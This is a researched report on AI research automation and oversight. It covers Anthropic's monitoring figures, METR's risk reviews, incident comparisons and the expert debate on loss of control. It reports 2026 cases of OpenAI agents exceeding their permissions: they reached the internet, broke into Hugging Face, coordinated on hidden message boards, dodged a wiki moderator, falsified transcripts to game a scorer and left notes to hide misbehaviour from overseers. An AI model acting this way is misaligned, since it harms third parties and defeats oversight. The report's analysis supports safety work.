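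Burnham was more definite about the danger, and told the committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February. That is at least 1.6 times as fast as before, similar to METR's estimates for Anthropic. It shows that the models' cyber skills improved faster, but not what part AI played in improving them.

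One company's benchmark scores can't establish that AI progress in general has doubled. They also can't show that Anthropic's models are improving as quickly at work without clear answers, because the index and most of Epoch's measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark. Companies can train a model on such tasks far more easily than on judging which research idea is worth pursuing. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated because the best models already answer most of the questions, leaving little room to measure further gains. The scores also don't measure whether the people at the company still understand how their newest model works.

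### What people still review

Anthropic's staff still supervise the research that Claude leads, but software does most of the checking. One monitor examines agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it assessed more than a billion decisions and, IT之家 reports, blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Another monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

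People therefore review about one in 2,000 of the transcripts this monitor flags. If each takes half an hour to read, reviewing all of them would take 1,250 full-time staff. Anthropic could afford to review more than 50, so the limit is partly a choice about resources. Reviewing just the top 50 works only if the monitor ranks the transcripts well. To find out what the monitor missed, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If they read 300 and found no serious problem, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained one.

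The low rate of blocked actions is also ambiguous, because agents may rarely attempt anything dangerous or the monitor may rarely detect it. Chan and Padarath's group therefore propose measuring the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow this gap because agents leave detailed logs, people accept constant monitoring of software but not of colleagues, and researchers could use the time they save on coding for review. But faster agents also produce more work to review, and a company with fewer researchers has fewer people who know its systems well enough to spot an error.

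Among the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend, several would show supervision falling behind:

- How often staff use AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.
- How researchers divide their time, including how much of it they spend on review.
- How many defects a company finds when it goes back over work that had already passed review.
- How often AI systems try to get round the company's controls.
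- Which systems and data agents have permission to use or change.

Metrics for tracking oversight are most useful in combination. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week for 100 code changes, or 12 minutes for each. If agents raise the number to 800, the reviewer has 90 seconds for each. That need not be a problem if automated tests now do most of the checking and later searches find no more missed defects than before. But if missed defects increase while staff rely more on AI for important decisions, oversight is not keeping up. Chan and colleagues identify this combination as a cause for significant concern, though checking past work for missed defects is also the most laborious of the metrics they propose.

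In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that the company used until July 2026 to monitor its internal agents, as Bot Mutiny also reports. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not confirmed this.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the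 published evidence suggested.

A separate review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Low risk due to limited capabilities is reassuring only while those limits last, and Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast. Once those limits no longer hold, the company would need its monitoring and alignment training to provide the protection that METR could not credit them with in July. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the UK institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

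## Cases in which automated systems acted before people could respond

Automated systems have already done damage before anyone stopped them. Four cases show how fast such systems acted, how long people took to notice, what stopped them and whether anyone could undo the harm. Two are failures of simple trading software, from 2010 and 2012. In the other two, from 2026, OpenAI's agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

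### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, explains that an investment firm had started an automatic selling program at 2:32 p.m. The program was set to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

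Under that rule, the program sold faster as trading volume rose. High-speed trading firms were raising the volume by buying the contracts and reselling them to one another, without bringing in buyers who would hold them. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the firm more than five hours.

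By 2:45:28, the price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise, although the firm's program kept selling until about 2:51. The halt worked without anyone having to find the cause or switch the program off.

Trading in individual shares stayed chaotic for several more minutes, with some selling for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. They did not cancel sales at half the usual price. Traders saw the crash as it happened, but regulators took almost five months to explain it. In 2015, US authorities charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

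### Halts that need no human decision

When US share prices crashed in May 2010, exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole stock market, but it applied only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10%, and the index fell slightly less than that. In June 2010 the exchanges began pausing trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

A more precise system began replacing these pauses in 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for the largest companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The whole market now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, which happened four times in March 2020.

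These halts take effect automatically and give people time to respond. They depend on somebody choosing a measurable sign of trouble in advance. Falling prices are a good sign of a crash, but a trading firm can ruin itself without moving most prices very far.

### Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order in the case, a technician had installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the last one. On that server, incoming customer orders activated an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program kept sending orders to the market because it didn't detect that it had already filled the customer orders. While handling 212 of them, it made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

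Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived.

Once trading began, staff had to look for the cause while the losses grew. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse by activating the old program on those servers too. Knight eventually stopped the orders but could not reverse most of the trades. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

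A simple automatic limit would have helped more than extra staff watching screens. The SEC found that Knight had not linked the account that accumulated the unwanted shares to any control on the firm's total exposure. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have such controls.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can find and use security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone built a shared message board and looked for ways to get credit for tasks they couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

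Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They mainly wanted clues about the automatic scorer, because they believed it would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the effort did not improve their scores.

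OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates, to which Hugging Face's accounts add the end of the intrusion:

- **12 May:** An agent in training leaves the first message asking other agents for help.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that they don't need to stop the test.
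- **5 July:** Another alert follows an outage that the agents caused. Staff take the affected system offline and rebuild it, which also erases the message board. Testing resumes on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents regain internet access and start a new message board.
- **11 July:** Agents enter Hugging Face's systems.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cuts off their access.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
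- **19 July:** OpenAI gets an alert at 12:03 UTC about other activity in its own systems. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37.
- **20 July:** The two companies compare evidence and find that they are investigating the same agents. OpenAI tells the public the next day.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the length of the recovered campaign at about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Over the whole campaign, the agents averaged one recorded action every 22 seconds. Knight's servers made more than 30,000 trades in 22 seconds.

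Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, and that the combined signals exposed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse the attack records in hours instead of days. It ran an openly available model on its own machines because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and had blocked its requests. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

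OpenAI took nine days from the break-in at Hugging Face to find that its own agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's systems, not from the break-in. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so investigators would probably have identified the source anyway, though perhaps later. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a research cluster.

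Much of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no changes to its public models or datasets. But the agents had also copied private data and code, and that could not be undone.

Training had rewarded some of the model's rule-breaking, and the agents that created the second message board had trained while the first one existed, so erasing the board left the habit in the model's weights. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model by 25 July, but four days later it found another version from the same family still running.

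### The German wiki incident

A group of OpenAI's agents had used a public website as a message board weeks earlier, during a task unrelated to hacking. They had to look up facts on the web within a time limit, and were supposed to be able to read websites but not write on them. The agents found a way to post on DSEWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, and exchanged answers and advice there.

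*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) traces the agents' activity from test edits on another wiki on 11 May to their first posts on DSEWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and began cleaning up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or one every 47 seconds. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return at the start of July.

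Clark reports that outside researchers later counted about 18,000 posts. The posts appeared under 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), although one agent may have used several.

OpenAI probably stopped the agents itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, notes that visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses came to the wiki on 21 and 22 June, just before the activity ended. The first posts had appeared there four weeks earlier. The public learned of the incident only on 4 September, when the researchers published their findings. Seetharaman and Satter (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, so it is unclear who at the company knew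 in June.

OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to misalignment examples it had already published, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. One of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the incident earlier. The company had 16 days between the end of the main activity on the wiki and the agents' return to the internet in July. But some of its staff had already seen similar behaviour in May, so it had the information it needed to act, though publicity might have put more pressure on it to do so.

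The posts did little lasting harm to the wiki, because people could delete them and the site kept a history of its edits. The moderator lost time, and OpenAI could no longer trust the results of a test in which agents had shared answers.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Speed | Time to notice | What stopped it | Could people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Price fell over 5% in 4.5 minutes | Immediate, but almost five months to explain | Automatic five-second halt | Mostly: prices recovered and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
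| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Warnings from 89 minutes before trading, which staff missed | Staff, after one repair that made it worse | Mostly not: over $460 million lost |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | About 17,600 actions in 4.5 days | Hugging Face: within 2.5 days of the break-in. OpenAI: nine days to identify its agents | Hugging Face cut access; OpenAI later shut down the tests | Partly: systems rebuilt, but private data copied |
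| German wiki, 2026 | About 18,000 posts in six weeks | Moderator: nine days. OpenAI: apparently four weeks | Probably OpenAI | Mostly: people could delete the posts |

The AI incidents were much slower than the trading failures. People also had more warning, since OpenAI received its first security alert two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face. Speed therefore doesn't explain well why nobody stopped the agents in time, although there were so many agents and messages that their activity would have been hard to understand.

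The trading programs couldn't change their approach. When staff interfered with Knight's program, it never looked for another way to trade, and disabling it ended the problem. OpenAI's agents, however, kept looking for new ways to reach their goal. Within three days of OpenAI rebuilding the system the agents had misused, they had regained internet access and a message board. The ZZZ pages on the wiki were a simpler response to a similar obstacle.

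Engineers can repair a fault that doesn't change by removing its cause, but closing one route may only lead an agent that still has the same goal to look for another. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found new routes by the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July, which left the agents no chance to adapt.

Unlike the trading systems, these agents adapted, but defenders in computer security have always faced people who change their methods. OpenAI acknowledges that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommends familiar defences such as narrow permissions and several independent barriers. More unusually, the intruders were a company's own test subjects, and no person had directed them to attack anyone. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking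 without authorisation.

The agents' intentions also differed from those of most human intruders. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents in Google DeepMind's experiment had also overcome their hesitation about cheating after seeing others do it.

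### Control regained, but only afterwards

People regained control in all four cases, so none was a loss of control in the narrow sense. Fairly ordinary failures delayed them. Knight's staff did not read the warning emails, and OpenAI's staff saw an alert but did not realise how serious it was. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what these agents had done, and the next incident may look different.

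Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters. Under the delay condition, this was slow enough for people to contain the fault, since an hour's delay would have left time to prevent most of the damage. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers, which would resemble an exchange's trading halt.

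People arguably regained control only after the harm had occurred, and partly because the agents ran out of time. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July. Hugging Face did not cut off access until the following day. Without time limits, the agents might have continued at full strength.

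Recovery also depended on reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found that, to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors used. If agents could falsify those logs on a large scale, people might stop the activity without being able to work out what had happened.

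Both readings fit the evidence. The delays resulted mainly from choices that OpenAI could have made differently, so they are weak evidence that people cannot control fast agents. But the recoveries are also weak evidence that people could stop more capable agents, because these agents stopped running when their tests were shut down, and few even tried to deceive human reviewers.

### The cases nobody hears about

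These four failures cannot show how often oversight fails, because they became known only when something went wrong and somebody found out. Successful safeguards attract much less attention. A pause that prevents a second flash crash may appear only as five quiet minutes in a trading record, and none of the thousands of actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked in August became a well-known incident.

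These cases also leave out failures that nobody detected. The wiki incident became public because the site had kept its edit history and a few researchers went looking for signs of agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that another researcher was sharing more sites within hours of the first researchers' report. Some of the agents' messages may have disappeared from sites that kept no history.

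METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Of the 24 cases from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's. This difference may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its agents behave.

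OpenAI began publishing reports of such behaviour under a new framework on 17 September. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep some incidents private. In one of the first six reports, a model in training had left notes telling its future self to "be transparent only if asked". OpenAI found many such notes, written to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the people overseeing the model.

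## Whether experts see a change in kind or in degree

People regained control in all four cases, so experts who expect a change in kind have to explain why a later failure would be different.

### One chance to get it right

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the best-known argument for a change in kind. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. They divide AI development at the point where a system could kill people or resist correction. Before that point, developers can try a method of aligning AI, see it fail and try another. After it, a failure might leave nobody able to try again, so the method has to work the first time, in conditions nobody could test beforehand.

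The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him the pretend dictator of a town, but Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out. His good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

Developers could trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power, and train it to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the system they worry about would not fall for a fake weapon, because it would have built a real one and understood it in detail. Studying a model's internal workings has a similar limit, because its successor may work differently. Even a group of superintelligent systems policing one another, like a larger version of Google DeepMind's juries, would have to succeed the first time it mattered.

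Soares had made a related prediction, called the "sharp left turn", in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that AI systems will at some point start to work well far outside the conditions of their training, and will be able to reshape the world as people can and chimpanzees can't. Soares also expects that their alignment will not carry over to these new conditions along with their abilities, but admits to "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it" at that point in the essay.

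Others expect alignment to carry over further than abilities do. A review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the systems. One reason for optimism is that language models learn a good deal about human values from human writing before developers train them how to behave. But a model can understand what people want without acting on it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway.

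Yudkowsky and Soares's position is the only one here that would clearly pass all three tests for a new kind of problem. Extra testing before the dividing point wouldn't help, crossing that point would make the safeguards fail, and nobody could undo the failure. But the position passes largely because of how they describe the danger. A critical review in Lawfare lists three questions their book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

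### Whether developers can learn from failures

Some safety researchers now think developers will get many chances to get alignment right. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail repeatedly and learn from it, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Garriga-Alonso's reasons are that new models are expensive, that they improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress has been smooth. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and the new figure holds even if alignment research makes no further progress.

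Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also believes that developers can improve their safeguards gradually, but he calls present work alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to break down once models are superhuman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are especially likely when systems become more powerful than people, because they then have many more ways to hide what they do. So even researchers who are encouraged by the results so far don't assume that safeguards will keep working once systems surpass people.

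Gradual progress might also produce warnings, such as a failed takeover attempt by a weaker AI. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try, perhaps because it expects more powerful systems to replace it. But a system with a 95% chance would be in a significantly new situation, and lessons from the failed attempt might not apply to it.

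*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, objects that no evidence could refute Yudkowsky and Soares. That is true of their final claim, because nobody can safely observe what happens after the dividing point. Soares's claim about alignment is easier to test, because developers could look for cases in which agents had a real opportunity to escape oversight and good reason to believe it was real. If successive generations of models turned down such opportunities as their abilities grew, that would be evidence against the claim. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not reliably aligned, but their failure came while people could still respond, as Garriga-Alonso would expect.

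### Russell's two transitions

Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes two transitions in an interview in Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026). The later one is the loss of control itself, when AI systems become capable enough to achieve their objectives whether or not people share them. The earlier one comes when the time left before that point is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Russell says that most people he talks to think the earlier transition has already happened. The article's headline goes further than his remarks, which place the loss of control in the future.

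Suppose researchers need ten more years to solve the control problem, and dangerous systems are twelve years away. Two years later, researchers need eight more years and the systems are ten years away. If AI progress then doubles in speed, the systems are only five years away, but the safety work still takes eight. The earlier transition has happened without an accident or any new ability that people could point to, which is why Russell calls it much harder to perceive than the later one.

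The example also shows that people could reverse the earlier transition, either by slowing AI development to its old pace or by doubling the speed of safety research so that it finished in four years. The earlier transition is therefore a difference in degree by the first and third tests. The later transition could be a difference in kind if it were permanent, although Russell says that "these are not sharp transitions", which fits the second test poorly.

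Nobody has a credible estimate of how long the control problem will take to solve, and it would take one to show that Russell's contacts are wrong. The best evidence that enough time remains would be a method that reliably fixed the known faults in one generation of models and kept working in the next.

### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for a change in degree. By their definition, a "normal" technology can still have large effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. An agent that knows customs law better than any lawyer has little power if it can only draft letters for a shop owner to sign.

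Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and rules determine how much power a capable AI system gets. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume instead that greater capability inevitably brings greater power. *AI as Normal Technology* lists ways to limit that power without perfect alignment or a person approving every step, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

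The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for this view, because the agents used their capability to gain power that nobody had given them. But OpenAI recommended narrow permissions and several independent barriers only after the attack, so it doesn't show that such safeguards fail when a company uses them properly. The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be stronger if agents repeatedly got past all these safeguards at a company that kept spending money to improve them.

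Narayanan has become more cautious about recursive self-improvement. In 2025, O'Reilly quoted him as saying that even recursive self-improvement would not "be an exception to these patterns". In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This exception is new, though it doesn't flatly contradict his earlier remark, which was about how AI spreads through society.

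In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He still expects no sudden change, even if AI can do every task that people can specify. He thinks people would do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks, which would give them enough chances to check what AI was doing. He points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

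But Narayanan thinks this balance could break if AI ran the whole process of building its successors without people. He considers such a closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. So one of the main proponents of the view that AI brings a change in degree now accepts that a change in kind is possible. His threshold depends on how independent the systems are, rather than on how capable or fast they are. If companies kept automating research tasks and found less and less work left for people between those tasks, that would count against his prediction that people will remain involved.

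In a May 2026 article in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against "extraordinary" government action, such as restricting what companies can release before any harm has occurred. They would rather spend money on making society resilient, because a ban depends on a single barrier that other countries could get around within months. Their argument is mainly about people misusing AI. It applies less well to an AI system that acts on its own inside the company that built it, because restricting that system also restricts the source of the harm.

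### Continuous but very fast

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that AI would transform the economy gradually before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At the recent rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

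If progress is continuous, each system is a little better than the last, and people can learn from its faults before the next arrives. That supports the view that the change is one of degree, but it doesn't guarantee enough time to learn. In November 2026, Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

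Christiano wants the companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent model partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies would then lose a safeguard they have today, the choice to slow down or stop if they see their own models going wrong.

His new forecast could also prove his old one wrong. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled within a single year soon afterwards, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. A large jump in capability between one model and the next would be further evidence against continuous progress. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before doesn't show that progress is discontinuous, because progress can accelerate without jumps.

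The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth on this scale will happen at all. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence needs unusually strong evidence and lacks it. His reasons include some of the obstacles that Naam and Chan's group disagree about, such as ideas getting harder to find. Huge increases in computing power have also often produced only steady gains in performance.

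If Thorstad is right, AI may never reach the level of ability at which Yudkowsky and Soares expect safeguards to fail. Several years of accelerating progress without matching growth in chips and staff would be strong evidence against his view, but a single year of faster progress at one company is only weak evidence. Slower growth would not prevent every loss of control, because people can gradually hand control to systems no more intelligent than they are.

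### Giving up control a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how this could happen without any AI system seizing power. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can replace people in those roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, and people lose the influence they would need to object.

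Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. The shop's owner might let the agent set prices because a rival's agent does it better than any person, and later let go of the one employee who knew how to set them. The owner can still switch the agent off, but could not run the shop without it. If every shop does the same, a town can lose the ability to run its own shops, even though nobody chose that outcome.

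AI companies plan to automate their own research. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that this necessarily reduces human oversight, because people do not have enough attention to follow all the agents the companies hope to use. Researchers would increasingly rely on AI-written reports of what other AI systems had done. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that as systems become more capable, "the results become harder to interpret". OpenAI has also said that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely.

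Gradual disempowerment could pass two of the three tests. A company that pays for more human judgement may lose business to one that doesn't, so more spending by individual companies would not solve the problem, although a rule binding all of them might. The result could also be permanent. But gradual disempowerment, like other passive losses of control, has no identifiable threshold, so it is not a new kind of problem by the definition used here, even if it ends as badly as an AI takeover.

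This is partly a weakness of the second test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, but still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return.

If companies and governments took decisions back from AI and continued to prosper, that would be evidence against gradual disempowerment. The software companies that still need their engineers provide weak evidence of this kind, but most are still adding AI to their work, so they haven't shown how easily they could remove it.

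### What 25 researchers said

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty identified the automation of AI research as "one of the most severe and urgent AI risks".

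These 20 researchers do not necessarily all expect a change in kind. In 18 interviews, researchers called automated research dangerous because it would amplify other risks. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models", which describes a change in degree. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than human understanding or institutions could adapt. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews.

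The sample was small, and the participants were probably more interested in the subject than AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found some by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and recommendations, although they deliberately looked for people who disagreed. Douglas and Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had already published a view on how people might lose control.

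The first author alone identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude sorted some of the answers into categories, so the counts can depend on how they did this. In the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use. Later in the paper, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer to a similar question expected companies to keep such models internal.

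People at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers had seen earlier objections fail as their models improved. Some academics said that colleagues might ridicule anyone who raised the subject, and sceptics pointed out that companies have reasons to exaggerate to investors.

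Field and colleagues also asked interviewees what would change their minds, and AI has since roughly met some of the conditions they named. One professor named a model that could write 10,000 lines of correct code. Agents have since translated all of Bun's code, with some errors. A company researcher was waiting for AI to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. The researcher thought this might take five more doublings of task length, at one every four months, which would have put it around May 2027. METR credited GPT-6 Astra with roughly that ability in November 2026. The interviews are therefore a better guide to how researchers reason than to what they believe now.

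### Why new evidence may not settle it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one now. They disagreed widely about how likely it is and how it compares with other risks from AI.

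They also disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. The report describes four ways the automation of AI research could develop:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and human involvement falls towards zero.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress going, and capabilities level off.
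- **Bottleneck:** AI takes over some tasks, such as coding, but people still do others, and these limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding work:** Research moves quickly, but people keep finding that it needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

People stay closely involved in the last two cases, so research can become very fast without removing them. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep finding new tasks that are hard to automate. Watching for this would also test Narayanan's prediction about the work between tasks.

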